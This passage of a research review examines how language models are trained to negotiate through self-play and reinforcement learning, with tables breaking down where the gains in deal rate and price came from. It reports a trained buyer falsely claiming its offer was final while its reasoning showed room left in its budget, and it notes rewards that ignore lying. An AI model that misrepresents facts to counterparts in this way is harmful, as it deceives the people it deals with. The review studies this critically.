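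Their evidence that deception helps is weak, however. They report that allowing it raised the deal rate by 10.62 percentage points and the buyer's score by 0.10. But with one product for sale, the average deal rate across the five models in their results is 78.4% without permission to deceive and 78.6% with it, and the buyer's score rises by 0.07. The 10.62 points match the difference in deal rate between selling one product and selling several, with deception allowed in both cases.

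All the counterparts in these experiments were models, and odd behaviour worked on some of them. In one published transcript of a negotiation over a bicycle, GPT-4o-mini, the buyer, offered $350. The seller came down to $375, and GPT-4o-mini then lowered its offer to $340 but still got a deal. Oh and colleagues expect a human seller would have stopped negotiating.

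## Repeated fine-tuning on a model's own best negotiations

Liao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, changed the model's weights instead of adding a critic's advice to the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 play Facebook's game of books, hats and balls against a copy of itself, trained it on the transcripts that scored best, and repeated this for ten rounds. Its payoff rose 14-fold against a copy and sixfold against people. Most of that increase came from completing negotiations that the model had mishandled before fine-tuning.

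### Keeping the above-average transcripts

Researchers call this kind of fine-tuning on selected transcripts filtered behaviour cloning. Each round had four steps.

1. Two copies of the current model play 500 games. Each game produces two transcripts, one from each player's side.
2. A program averages all 1,000 scores.
3. The program keeps every transcript that scored above the average and discards the rest.
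4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the transcripts that passed, and the updated model plays the next round.

Suppose an early round has four games. Two fail, so all four players in them score zero, and the others end 9–4 and 6–5. The average of the eight scores is 3. All four players who reached a deal scored above that, so the program keeps their transcripts, including that of the player who got only 4 points. The model therefore learns mainly how to reach a deal.

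In a later round, all four games succeed, ending 9–4, 8–3, 7–6 and 6–5. The average of the eight scores is now 6, so only the transcripts that scored above it (9, 8 and 7) pass, and the model learns from players who got good terms.

GPT-3.5 started even worse off than the first example. It averaged 0.4 points against a copy of itself, so a single point was enough to pass the filter. It completed 6.8% of its games, which would leave about 34 of the 500 to learn from. Two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored above zero too rarely to improve.

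The filter is also crude because it compares scores from games with different point values. A player who wants only the hats can score 10 with little skill if the other player hardly cares about them. GRPO reduces this problem by comparing attempts at the same task.

Discarding the failures keeps training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that pushing a model away from bad examples can ruin it, a risk that disappears when the model imitates only good ones. But discarding failures may also weaken results. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training AI agents, reports that such methods tend to do worse than standard RL, particularly on reasoning tasks.

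### Three objectives for one game

In this version each player submits a list of the items they want and, as in 2017, both score zero if the entries conflict. Liao and colleagues varied how much each player cared about the other's points:

reward = own points + λ × the other player's points

The table applies the formula to the earlier scenario with four books, two hats and a ball. Each cell gives the first player's reward, then the second's.

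| Objective | λ | One hat each | Both hats to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0 | 5 and 8 | 10 and 6 |
| Cooperative | 1 | 13 and 13 | 16 and 16 |
| Strictly competitive | −1 | −3 and 3 | 4 and −4 |

The mixed objective is that of the original game. Under the cooperative objective, both players want the split with the highest total. Under the strictly competitive objective, the rewards always add up to zero, so one player can gain only what the other loses.

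### Why the guarantee stops at zero-sum games

Self-play took AlphaGo past the best human players. For some two-player zero-sum games, some self-play methods provably find a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does, given enough computing power and a large enough model. This guarantee holds even though the program practised only against itself.

Bargaining has no such strategy. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) show that any deal that splits the whole surplus is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In the bicycle sale, one pair of copies might settle on a price of $90 and another on $50. Both habits are stable, but a seller that insists on $90 and a buyer that insists on $50 will make no deal and lose the $60 surplus.

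Even in zero-sum games, the proof does not cover ten rounds of imitating above-average transcripts. An agent that practices against its latest copy can also end up beating its recent versions but losing to older ones. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) therefore kept earlier versions as practice opponents in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

Their experiments also show how self-play can go wrong outside zero-sum games. They used ordinary RL to train pairs of language models on three games in which a player gains by being greedy, but both do worse if both are greedy. After training, the models played greedily in all three. In one game, each player claims some hats, books and balls, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. Two players who claim everything each get half of everything, although both could do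 better by taking the items they value most. In the Berkeley game, two players who claim everything get nothing, and the filter discards their transcripts. This difference in the rules may be one reason self-play produced more agreement in the Berkeley game.

### Scores against copies and people

The table shows results before and after training for two of the objectives. Cooperative payoffs are about twice as large because they count both players' points.

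| Objective | Counterpart | Deal rate | Payoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 0.4 → 5.8 | 14 times |
| Mixed | People | 13.3% → 76.5% | 0.8 → 4.9 | 6 times |
| Cooperative | Copy | 6.8% → 91.0% | 0.7 → 12.1 | 17 times |
| Cooperative | People | 32.7% → 64.0% | 4.6 → 11.6 | 2.5 times |

For the human tests, Liao and colleagues invited 60 screened workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected 1,175 games. Each worker got $1.00 for accepting the task and $0.10 per game, plus a bonus of $0.20 per point in the mixed game or $0.10 per point in the cooperative game, where scores run about twice as high. A score of 6 in a mixed game earned a worker $1.30. Average total pay was about $37. In 2017, Facebook had paid $0.10 per game, plus $0.05 for a perfect score of 10. When Liao's team tried that scheme, workers rushed through games because they could earn more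 by playing more games than by bargaining well.

The large multiples reflect GPT-3.5's low starting scores. GPT-4, with no training on the game, scored 4.3 under the mixed objective and 8.8 under the cooperative one. A model that started with those scores and finished with GPT-3.5's final scores would have improved by factors of only 1.3 and 1.4. Two copies of a model can average at most 7.5 in the mixed game, so a model starting at 4.3 could not double its score.

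The multiple for the cooperative game is smaller with people because they helped the untrained model, for example by suggesting which items to propose. They had less reason to help in the mixed game. The reported percentages are consistent with samples of about 50 human games per version of the model, so the untrained model's 0.8 may come from as few as six completed deals.

### Completed deals or better terms?

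Before training, 1% of mixed games between copies of the model ended because a model broke the format rules five times in a row, while more than 90% ended with two incompatible lists of items. The model often invented items or lost track of what its items were worth. In the cooperative game, it made formatting errors in 56% of games, and these errors ended 22% of games early. After training, fewer than 1% of games had such errors.

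In the mixed game, the average points per completed deal (the payoff divided by the deal rate) barely changed, rising from about 5.9 to 6.0 against a copy and from 6.0 to 6.4 against people. If that average had stayed the same, the higher deal rate would still have raised the payoff to about 5.7 against a copy and 4.6 against people. The higher deal rate therefore accounts for more than 90% of both gains. Because the starting scores are so low, rounding could reduce that share, but only to around 85% at worst.

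Better terms mattered more in the cooperative game. When the model played a copy of itself, points per completed deal rose from about 10.3 to 13.3, though the higher deal rate still explains roughly three-quarters of the total gain. The trained models often told each other exactly what their items were worth, which makes it easy to give each item to the player who values it more. The gain against people can't be divided between deal rate and terms in the same way, because the peak score of 11.6 came before the tenth round and the deal rate was measured after it.

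Liao and colleagues also correlated the training round with the score in the mixed game. The correlation was 0.44 across all games between copies and still 0.34 across completed deals, so later deals were somewhat better. The copies' average score rises only if they complete more deals or match the items better to their values. Tougher bargaining can't explain the gain, because points that one copy wins from the other leave the average unchanged. The matching did improve, since by their figures the fraction of completed deals in which neither copy could have gained without hurting the other rose from about 32% to 48%. With people, that fraction stayed at around two-thirds.

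Tougher bargaining could have shown up only in the tests with humans, but the rise there from 6.0 to 6.4 points per deal is too small to establish it with so few games.

Liao and colleagues conclude that self-play did not appear to teach strategic reasoning or negotiation tactics. In the mixed game, the conversations became shorter and used fewer different words. They suspect that long arguments tended to derail and score zero, so the filter removed them. If so, the training discouraged the kind of persistent haggling that Facebook's agents had learned.

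The researchers report no rise in persuasion or deception, but their measurements were poorly suited to finding either. They used GPT-4 to check whether messages and proposals were consistent with the game so far, and consistency improved with training. This check can detect when a model misstates its own values, but it can't distinguish lying from forgetting.

A further experiment supports the view that GPT-3.5 mostly learned how to finish a game. The researchers fine-tuned it once on 300 successful human games from the 2017 data, and separately on a similar number played by GPT-4. Its mixed-game payoff against people reached 4.8 with the human games and 4.2 with the GPT-4 games, close to the 4.9 it reached through self-play alone. Adding two rounds of self-play raised these scores to 5.7 and 5.8, but they fell to 5.5 and 3.6 after a third.

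Unlike in some of Facebook's early runs, the English also did not deteriorate, even though the main training used no human dialogues. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the language to drift, or that better language models are less prone to drift.

### A private convention under strict competition

Under the strictly competitive objective, copies of the model playing each other always average a reward of zero, and few games produced a positive score. The researchers therefore loosened the filter to keep zero-scoring games that ended in a valid deal. The copies got better at reaching deals with each other. But the model did not improve in the 100 games it played against GPT-4 after each round of fine-tuning, and in preliminary tests with people about 95% of games failed.

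The model had learned to submit the other player's share instead of its own. Suppose two players agree that one takes three books and the other takes two hats and a ball. If both submit the other's share, the lists still add up, so the game records a deal with the shares swapped. A human, however, submits their own share. If the human was due the hats and the ball, both players claim those items, nobody claims the books, and the deal fails. Liao and colleagues attribute the problem to the shortage of successful games, because with so few examples to imitate, an odd pattern in some of them could become the model's usual behavior.

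The objective gives players little reason to agree. A player who claims every item can't lose, because either the two lists conflict and both players score zero, or the other player has claimed nothing and loses by 10 points. The zero-sum guarantee is therefore of little use here, since a player can satisfy it by refusing every compromise. A higher deal rate under these rules is not evidence of better play.

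### Better starting models and borrowed transcripts

Newer models leave much less room for such gains. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter model on the same game. Its score rose from 0.583 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 13%. GPT-5.1 scored 0.671 without this training. In their version of the game, one player accepts the other's proposal, so an agreement can't fail because two lists don't match.

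The same researchers also trained models to haggle over Craigslist listings. RL alone did not improve the small model, because its own attempts almost never included an extreme opening offer, so there were no successes of that kind to reinforce. Its score rose from 0.318 to 0.583 when they first fine-tuned it on example negotiations with such openings and then applied RL. In their price negotiations, 78% of the buyer's opening offers were below its target price after training, compared with 3% before.

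A model can also learn firmness from other models' transcripts. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) gave one model $100 and had another ask it for a donation. The asking model was told not to threaten, coerce or deceive, and the model with the money was told to keep as much as it could. A 4-billion-parameter model gave away 95% of the money when it was the one being asked, but only 1% after it was trained to imitate two models that almost never gave anything. Training the same small model to ask for money raised the share it received from 44% to 68%, but it got only 2% from the version trained to refuse. A model that refuses in this game keeps its $100, whereas a seller who turns down every offer for the bicycle earns nothing.

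## A buyer trained by reinforcement learning on price

The self-play filter mainly taught GPT-3.5 to finish a game. Two years later, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much larger change in the terms of the deals. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy consumer goods, with a reward that a program computed from the price. The buyer closed more deals, and its share of the surplus rose from 24% to 84%. Its opening bids also became much lower. The researchers attribute the gains partly to persuasion, but they did not test whether the buyer's words affected the price.

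### Products with two hidden limits

Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, collected the Amazon price histories of 930 products and turned each into a bargaining problem. The highest past price is the list price, which both sides see. The lowest past price is the seller's cost, which only the seller knows. The buyer's budget is 80% of the list price, and only the buyer knows it.

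Costs average 51% of the list price. For a typical $100 product, the buyer can pay up to $80 and the seller needs at least $51, which leaves $29 to divide. For about 5% of the products, the cost is higher than the budget, and the buyer should walk away.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on 802 of these products and kept 128 for testing. The buyer and seller both started as Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and training changed only the buyer's weights. The buyer goes first, and each side gets up to six turns. In each turn, a model writes its reasoning, a message, and an action such as a bid, an acceptance or a decision to quit. The other side sees the message and the action but not the reasoning.

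One rule prevents the seller from accepting less than its cost, a mistake that models do make. In a negotiation that Xia and colleagues printed, the buyer gave the list price of a $399 watch as $9, and a GPT-3.5 seller whose cost was $329 then sold it for $29. Without the rule, RL could have rewarded the buyer for confusing the seller into taking a loss.

### How the reward scores a price

For a completed deal, the formula is

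reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

When a profitable deal is possible, this is the buyer's share of the surplus. The paper's sample product is a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so the surplus is $32.76.

| Outcome | Buyer's reward |
|---|---|
| Deal at $30 | 26 / 32.76 = 0.79 |
| Deal at $45 | 11 / 32.76 = 0.34 |
| Deal at $56 | 0 |
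| No deal | 0 |
| Bid above $56, or a reply in the wrong format | −1, and the negotiation ends |

The buyer earns no more reward for paying its whole budget than for walking away. The penalty for bidding even one dollar over budget is larger than the reward for the best possible deal on the cologne. This buyer therefore has a much stronger incentive to stay within its budget than the models that Bergemann and colleagues trained.

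The vertical bars matter when a product's cost exceeds the budget, because they keep the denominator positive. Any price the seller could accept then gives the buyer a score of −1 or lower, although the researchers treat −1 as the lowest possible reward.

The formula doesn't include what the buyer writes or how much profit the seller makes. A $30 deal earns 0.79 whether the buyer got it by patience, flattery or lying. The same kind of reward also works for sellers, as in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which trains a seller to deal with several buyers at once.

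The researchers used GRPO, with 64 products per update and eight negotiations for each product, so sixty updates took about 31,000 negotiations. They removed the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting version, but the trained buyer's published messages are still in ordinary English.

### Four phases in sixty updates

Before training, the model usually opened close to its budget, as earlier models had. In the 2024 tests by Xia and colleagues, the average first bids of fourteen chat models ranged from 81% to 100% of the budget, which left little room for a gain in the rest of the negotiation.

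The buyer's opening bids dropped sharply in the first 12 updates. It also learned almost immediately to stay within its budget, and did so for the rest of training.

Between updates 12 and 20, the low bids stopped working. Opening bids fell to their lowest so far, negotiations ran long, more of them failed than at any other time in training, and the average reward stopped rising.

The buyer's average reward can stay almost the same while its behaviour changes a great deal, as a made-up group of eight negotiations over the cologne shows. If all eight end at $45, the average reward is 0.34. If three end at $27 and five fail, the average is 0.33. GRPO can still learn from the second group, because the three deals have an advantage of +1.29 and the five failures −0.77. The next update reinforces whatever the successful negotiations had in common, which might be a quicker second concession.

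From update 20 to 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and the deal rate recovered. From update 30 to 60, opening bids fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues call this last phase "advanced persuasion". They reason that the seller tolerated low bids late in training because the buyer had become better at persuading it, and they cite longer negotiations as a sign of this. That sign is less clear in their appendix, where they describe negotiations in which a deal was possible as longest around update 20 and shorter in the final phase.

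The buyer could also have kept its deals by timing its bids better. A low opening bid doesn't have to lose the deal if the next two or three bids rise quickly enough to reach a price the seller will take. The training curves show the first bid, the deal rate, the surplus share and the length, but not the bids between the opening and the deal, so they don't show whether the buyer changed its concessions.

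The buyer may also have learned to exploit a weakness in this seller. In one printed negotiation, the seller accepted a bid after reasoning privately that it would make a reasonable profit and should close quickly "before running out of turns". Against a seller that tries to close before the turn limit, a buyer can do well by bidding low and waiting, whatever it says.

### Two negotiations over the same cologne

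The researchers print one negotiation from before training and one from after it, both over the cologne with the $56 budget.

| Turn | Untrained buyer bids | Seller's reply | Trained buyer bids | Seller's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | Asks for $60 | $10 | Asks for $30 |
| 2 | $56 | Accepts | $25 | Asks for $35 |
| 3 | | | $30 | Accepts |

The untrained buyer gained none of the surplus from its deal. In its private reasoning, it described the seller's $60 price as within its $56 budget. It then offered $56 and truthfully called this its maximum. The trained buyer paid $30 and kept 79% of the surplus.

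With its last bid, the trained buyer wrote, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." This misrepresented its limit, which was $56, and put pressure on the seller. In the same turn, its private reasoning had noted that the seller's price of $35 was still under its budget. The paper discusses the statement as persuasion and does not measure honesty, which Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured in their own 2026 experiment.

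One transcript can't show that training taught the buyer to bluff. The seller was the original model, with no bargaining training, and it bluffed too, claiming that it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. To find out what training changed, the researchers would need to count the buyer's false claims about its budget in all the test negotiations, before and after.

It is also unclear whether the bluff lowered the price. The seller's private reasoning before it accepted mentions that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, which is some evidence that it did. But the seller had already named $30 in its first reply. Two more turns of haggling, including the claimed final offer, only brought the price back to $30 after the seller had raised it to $35.

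Most of the difference between the two negotiations appeared in the first exchange. The seller answered a bid of $50 by asking for $60, and a bid of $10 by asking for $30. That looks like anchoring, though with only one negotiation of each kind, it could be chance.

The trained buyer's opening probably came from its prompt, which includes a sample turn, taken from Xia and colleagues, in which a buyer cites a tight budget and offers $10 for an apple listed at $15. The trained buyer opened on the $70 cologne by offering $10 and saying it was "really tight on budget". Training may have made the model more likely to copy the sample. This could affect how easily the method works elsewhere, because Hua and colleagues found that RL alone did not help a small model whose own attempts almost never included an extreme opening. Retraining with a different sample price would show how much the example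 contributed.

### Where the rise in reward came from

On the 128 test products, the trained buyer did far better against the training seller than any other model in the comparison.

| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Surplus share | Bids over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 0.24 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.84 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.44 | 0% |
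| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.354 | 84.4% | 0.43 | 0.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 0.37 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.112 | 79.3% | 0.17 | 2.3% |

The reward rose by 0.754. As in the bicycle example, the payoff is the deal rate times the surplus share, but here we also subtract the penalties. For the trained buyer, 0.92 × 0.84 minus 0.001 for over-budget bids gives 0.77, very close to the reported reward. For the untrained buyer, the same calculation gives 0.07, while the reported reward is 0.013.

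| Change after training | Part of the 0.754 rise |
|---|---|
| Fewer bids over budget | 0.10 |
| More completed deals | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Larger surplus share | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| Not explained by these figures | 0.06 |

The ranges reflect the order of the calculation, because an extra deal adds little if the buyer gets its old 24% share and much more if it gets 84%. The unexplained part comes almost entirely from the untrained model, which may have lost points for badly formatted replies.

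The larger share therefore accounts for 58% to 73% of the rise. This is the reverse of the Berkeley result. On a typical $100 product, the untrained buyer's share means a price of about $73 and the trained buyer's a price of about $56.

Most of the buyer's gain came from the seller. If all the completed deals were within both sides' price limits, the seller's payoff fell from 56% of the available surplus to 15%. Joint welfare still rose, from 73% to 92%, because fewer possible deals failed.

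GPT-5.4 closed as many deals as the trained buyer but got about half its share of the surplus, and a Qwen model nearly eight times the trained buyer's size did much worse. This comparison with larger models needs some caution because the trained buyer had practised about 31,000 times against the same seller, which the other models first faced in the test.

They also had no chance to learn how the dataset sets its limits. The budget is always 80% of the list price and the cost averages 51% of it, so a buyer trained on 802 examples can learn roughly how far below its budget the seller's limit tends to be. The test products follow the same rules, so some of the trained buyer's advantage could come from learning this pattern rather than from skill at bargaining. A test on products with a different relation between cost and list price would separate the two.

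### An unfamiliar seller and three difficult ones

The researchers next replaced the seller with GPT-5.4, which the buyer had never trained against. They also tested three personalities by adding a short paragraph to the original seller's instructions. The begging seller pleads for a better price at every turn, the insulting seller uses abuse and threats, and the unyielding seller refuses almost every offer.

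In the table, "bargained ratio" is the paper's name for the surplus share. The GPT-5.4 buyer is the version with high reasoning, and its figures for the last two sellers come from the appendix.

| Seller | Trained buyer's deal rate | Trained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's bargained ratio | GPT-5.4 buyer's deal rate | GPT-5.4 buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 0.408 | 0.408 | 91.4% | 0.182 |
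| Begging | 76.6% | 0.695 | 0.699 | 89.3% | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 73.2% | 0.499 | 0.501 | 63.7% | 0.227 |
| Unyielding | 40.0% | 0.117 | 0.133 | 6.6% | 0.026 |

The trained buyer's reward and bargained ratio are almost the same in every row, which can't be right if the ratio counts only completed deals, as the paper defines it. The buyer closed 75% of its negotiations against GPT-5.4. If it had kept 40.8% of the surplus in those deals and earned nothing in the rest, its reward would have been at most 0.306.

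The ratio in these tests therefore seems to be an average over all negotiations, with failures counted as zero. The results for other buyers facing GPT-5.4 fit this reading. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning has a ratio of 0.130 and bid over budget in 0.8% of negotiations. Subtracting 0.008 from 0.130 gives 0.122, its reported reward.

Dividing the ratio by the deal rate then gives the trained buyer's share in completed deals, which is about 54% against GPT-5.4, 91% against the begging seller, 68% against the insulting one and 33% against the unyielding one. If both columns instead leave out failed negotiations, the trained buyer's payoff against GPT-5.4 is 0.306 and the GPT-5.4 buyer's is 0.167, so the trained buyer is ahead on either reading.

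#### Better terms, fewer deals against GPT-5.4

The trained buyer and the GPT-5.4 buyer both earned about half as much against GPT-5.4 as against the seller used in training, which suggests that GPT-5.4 is a harder seller to bargain with. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that their buyer learned strategies that transfer, not just tricks that work on one opponent. The result partly supports this conclusion, because the trained buyer kept its lead, which it should have lost if it had learned only its training partner's quirks.

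However, the trained buyer failed to reach a deal in one in four negotiations with GPT-5.4, compared with about one in eleven for the GPT-5.4 buyer. Joint welfare was therefore around 75% of the available surplus with the trained buyer and 91% with GPT-5.4 on both sides. The trained buyer has not negotiated with people, but Facebook's agents did in 2017 and showed a similar pattern. They won better terms but lost deals, and in their case the lost deals cancelled the benefit.

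#### Budget discipline matters more with tougher sellers

The untrained model's most expensive mistake was bidding over its budget, which it did more often when the seller was less willing to lower the price. It did so in 10% of negotiations with the original seller, 32% with GPT-5.4 as the seller and 37% with the unyielding seller.

The trained buyer goes over budget less often, and the penalties it avoids this way alone account for 14% of the rise in reward against the original seller, 47% against GPT-5.4 and 73% against the unyielding seller. Much of the apparent improvement in bargaining against tough opponents therefore comes from the buyer no longer breaking its instructions by exceeding its budget.

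#### Begging did not pay

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024) found that a model could raise its payoff by 20% against GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. Begging did not help the seller against the trained buyer. The buyer's reward fell from 0.766 to 0.695, but only because more negotiations failed. When the two agreed, the buyer took a larger share than usual, and the seller's payoff fell from about 15% of the surplus to about 7%.

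The researchers write that general-purpose models show "artificial empathy" towards this seller. Their results contain little evidence of it in GPT-5.4, the strongest of these models, whose reward fell only from 0.402 to 0.380.

#### Two sets of figures for GPT-5.4

For the insulting and unyielding sellers, the paper reports different results for the GPT-5.4 buyer in its main text and its appendix.

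| Seller | GPT-5.4's ratio, main text | GPT-5.4's ratio, appendix | Trained buyer's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 0.139 | 0.238 | 0.501 |
| Unyielding | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.133 |

In the main text, the trained buyer's ratio is therefore more than three times GPT-5.4's against the insulting seller and more than eight times against the unyielding one. In the appendix, the factors are about two and four. The paper does not explain the difference. The trained buyer wins in both versions, but its resistance to hostile sellers is less exceptional in the appendix.

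The insulting seller's instructions mention threats, but the seller has no action available to carry one out. The test therefore measures how well the buyer bargains when the seller's talk is hostile.

### Separating the offers from the words

There is good reason to suspect that the bids produced most of the gain. Xia and colleagues introduced the fixed schedule that Oh and colleagues later tested, in which a program chose every bid and a language model wrote only the accompanying message. Xia and colleagues report that the deal rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88% with this schedule. Even Phi-2, a small model trained mainly for coding and never tuned for conversation, went from closing 14% of possible deals to 88%.

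Those sellers were easy to exploit, though. Faced with the programmed bids, they also agreed to most of the deals where their cost exceeded the buyer's budget. The seller in the 2026 experiment could not agree to such deals. The bid schedule closed far fewer deals in the later tests by Oh and colleagues. A fixed bid schedule can work very well, but its success depends on the seller.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine ordinary models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts, first with messages and then with only numerical offers and replies. Without messages, the agreement rate fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the average negotiation went from 2.98 rounds to 3.15. The buyer's share, averaged over all the models, barely changed.

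Some individual models did depend on the messages. When GPT-5-mini bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% with messages to 51.3% without them. With two of Google's models, removing the messages favoured the seller. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change. None of these models had been trained to bargain, so a buyer trained by RL to persuade might lose more without messages than they did.

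Liu, Chen and colleagues could run the same test on their buyer. The trained model would still choose every bid, but a program would write the message as a plain sentence stating the bid. This would be fairer than complete silence, which might confuse a seller used to conversation. Any drop in the reward from 0.77 would measure how much the model's own wording had contributed.

As a further check, the opposite swap would have the untrained model choose the bids and the trained one write the messages, much as He and colleagues separated moves from wording in 2018. If persuasion is a separate skill from bidding, the seller should accept lower bids when the trained model writes the messages. A narrower test would remove only the false claims about the budget, such as the one in the cologne negotiation.

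Neither swap would explain how the buyer lowered its opening bids again in the last phase of training without losing deals. To test whether this depended on persuasion, the researchers would have to repeat the training with numerical bids only. If the opening bids still dropped a second time and the deal rate again held at about 90%, the buyer would have managed it without persuasion.

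## A seller trained to bargain with several buyers at once

In July 2026, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* applied similar training to a seller with three possible buyers. The seller learned to find the buyer with the most money and hold out for a price near the list price. Its average reward was 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1, on a scale where 1 means always selling at the list price. Finding the richest buyer would have gained the seller little if it hadn't also held out for a high price, but only that buyer could pay the prices it got.

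### Three buyers, seven messages

The seller has one item to sell, with a cost and list price from the same Amazon data as before. The experimenters give one buyer a budget of 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80%, and the third 100–115%, in random order. A product listed at $100 typically costs the seller about $51. The poorest buyer usually can't cover that, and the middle buyer can pay about $73. The richest can pay the full list price or more, so a profitable sale is always possible.

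Each buyer negotiates privately and can't see the others' bids. All three must open at 25–30% of the list price, so their first bids reveal almost nothing about their budgets. The seller then writes to one buyer at a time, with at most three messages per buyer and seven in total. A buyer's earlier bids stay open until that buyer quits or reaches the message limit. The seller can therefore negotiate with other buyers without immediately losing a bid it already has, which is safer than in many real sales.

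The buyers are tough opponents, being frozen copies of the trained buyer from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The seller starts as the same untrained Qwen3-30B model from which that buyer started. For a completed deal, its reward is

reward = (price − cost) / (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1

The seller earns zero if it fails to sell. It earns −1 if it offers or accepts a price below cost, writes in the wrong format, or writes to a buyer who is no longer available.

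This reward compares the price with the list price rather than the buyer's budget, so it differs from the seller's share of the surplus. If the $100 product sells for $85 to a buyer who could have paid $107.50, the reward is 0.69 but the seller's share of the surplus is 0.60.

### Costs first, then deals, then prices

Training took 72 updates and about 37,000 negotiations. The researchers divide it into three phases.

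| Updates | Main change | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Negotiations with a price below cost fall from 25% to 0.5% | −0.27 → 0 |
| 12–30 | Deal rate rises from 46% to 62% | 0 → 0.07 |
| 30–72 | Average reward per completed deal rises from about 0.15 to 0.68 | 0.07 → 0.55 |

In the first phase, the seller learned to follow the rule against pricing below cost. Each violation lost it a full point, which explains nearly all of the negative starting reward. Avoiding this error accounted for a third of the total rise in reward, before the seller had otherwise improved its prices.

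In the second phase, the seller closed more deals by writing to fewer buyers, an average of 2.05 instead of 2.30. It mostly sold to whoever was closest to agreeing, at prices near cost, so the reward barely rose.

The seller then began to get higher prices and choose buyers better at the same time. It wrote to more buyers again, about 2.55 on average, and the share of its deals made with the richest buyer rose from 56% to 97%. The reward includes no bonus for finding that buyer, but the seller learned to do it because the other two couldn't pay a high price.

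### Contacting buyers is not the same as choosing well

The researchers tested the seller on 128 new products, with two negotiations for each.

| Seller | Reward | Deal rate | Reward per deal | Deals with richest buyer | Buyers contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.580 | 82.8% | 0.70 | 99.5% | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 68.0% | 0.18 | 38.2% | 2.94 |
| Kimi K2.6, with reasoning | 0.077 | 63.8% | 0.13 | 48.4% | 2.20 |
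| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.046 | 65.3% | 0.12 | 42.9% | 1.74 |
| Untrained | −0.151 | 35.5% | 0.05 | 57.1% | 2.39 |

GPT-5.1 with high reasoning messaged nearly every buyer but made most of its sales to the two poorer ones. A seller that chose at random among the buyers able to cover its cost would sell to the richest in roughly a third to a half of its deals, so messaging nearly all of them seems to have helped GPT-5.1 little.

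GPT-5.1 may have accepted the first profitable bid. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), models that shopped for restaurant meals and contractors chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time. Alternatively, GPT-5.1 may have recognised the richest buyer but failed to use the information. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models given a counterpart's preferences understood them accurately but did not reliably get better deals.

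The comparison leaves out newer models, although the buyer experiment three months earlier included GPT-5.4. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different set of markets and found that GPT-5.4's score fell only from 36.8 to 35.2 out of 100 when there were more buyers or sellers, compared with an average fall of 5.7 points across five models. That score rewards even splits as well as efficient deals, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5.4 would earn as the seller here.

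### Choosing a buyer and holding a price

On the typical $100 product, the rewards per deal correspond to average prices of about $53 for the untrained seller, $60 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning and $85 for the trained seller.

Choosing richer buyers would have gained the untrained seller almost nothing if it had still sold for around $53. Holding out for higher prices would have gained it more. If it had kept its original mix of buyers but got $85 from each rich one and a full middle budget of $73 from every other buyer, its average price would have been about $80. That is $27 more than before and $5 less than the trained seller's average.

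But this calculation overstates the benefit of holding the price, because a seller that insists on $85 from a buyer with $73 gets no sale. In practice, choosing the right buyer also keeps the deal rate from falling.

Besides choosing badly, GPT-5.1 sold for too little. Even the middle buyer could typically have paid $13 more than its average price.

Selling to the richest buyer also raises joint welfare, because the item goes to the person who values it most. The figures below are rough estimates for the $100 product, based on the assumption that GPT-5.1 made all its other sales to the middle buyer.

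| Seller | Seller's payoff | Buyers' combined payoff | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | $6 | $18 | $24 |
| Trained | $28 | $18 | $47 |

The buyers as a group do about as well with either seller. The trained seller's extra payoff roughly equals the value it creates by completing more sales and selling to the richest buyer. The seller's firmness on price determines who gets that value, most of which would have gone to the richest buyer at a price of $60.

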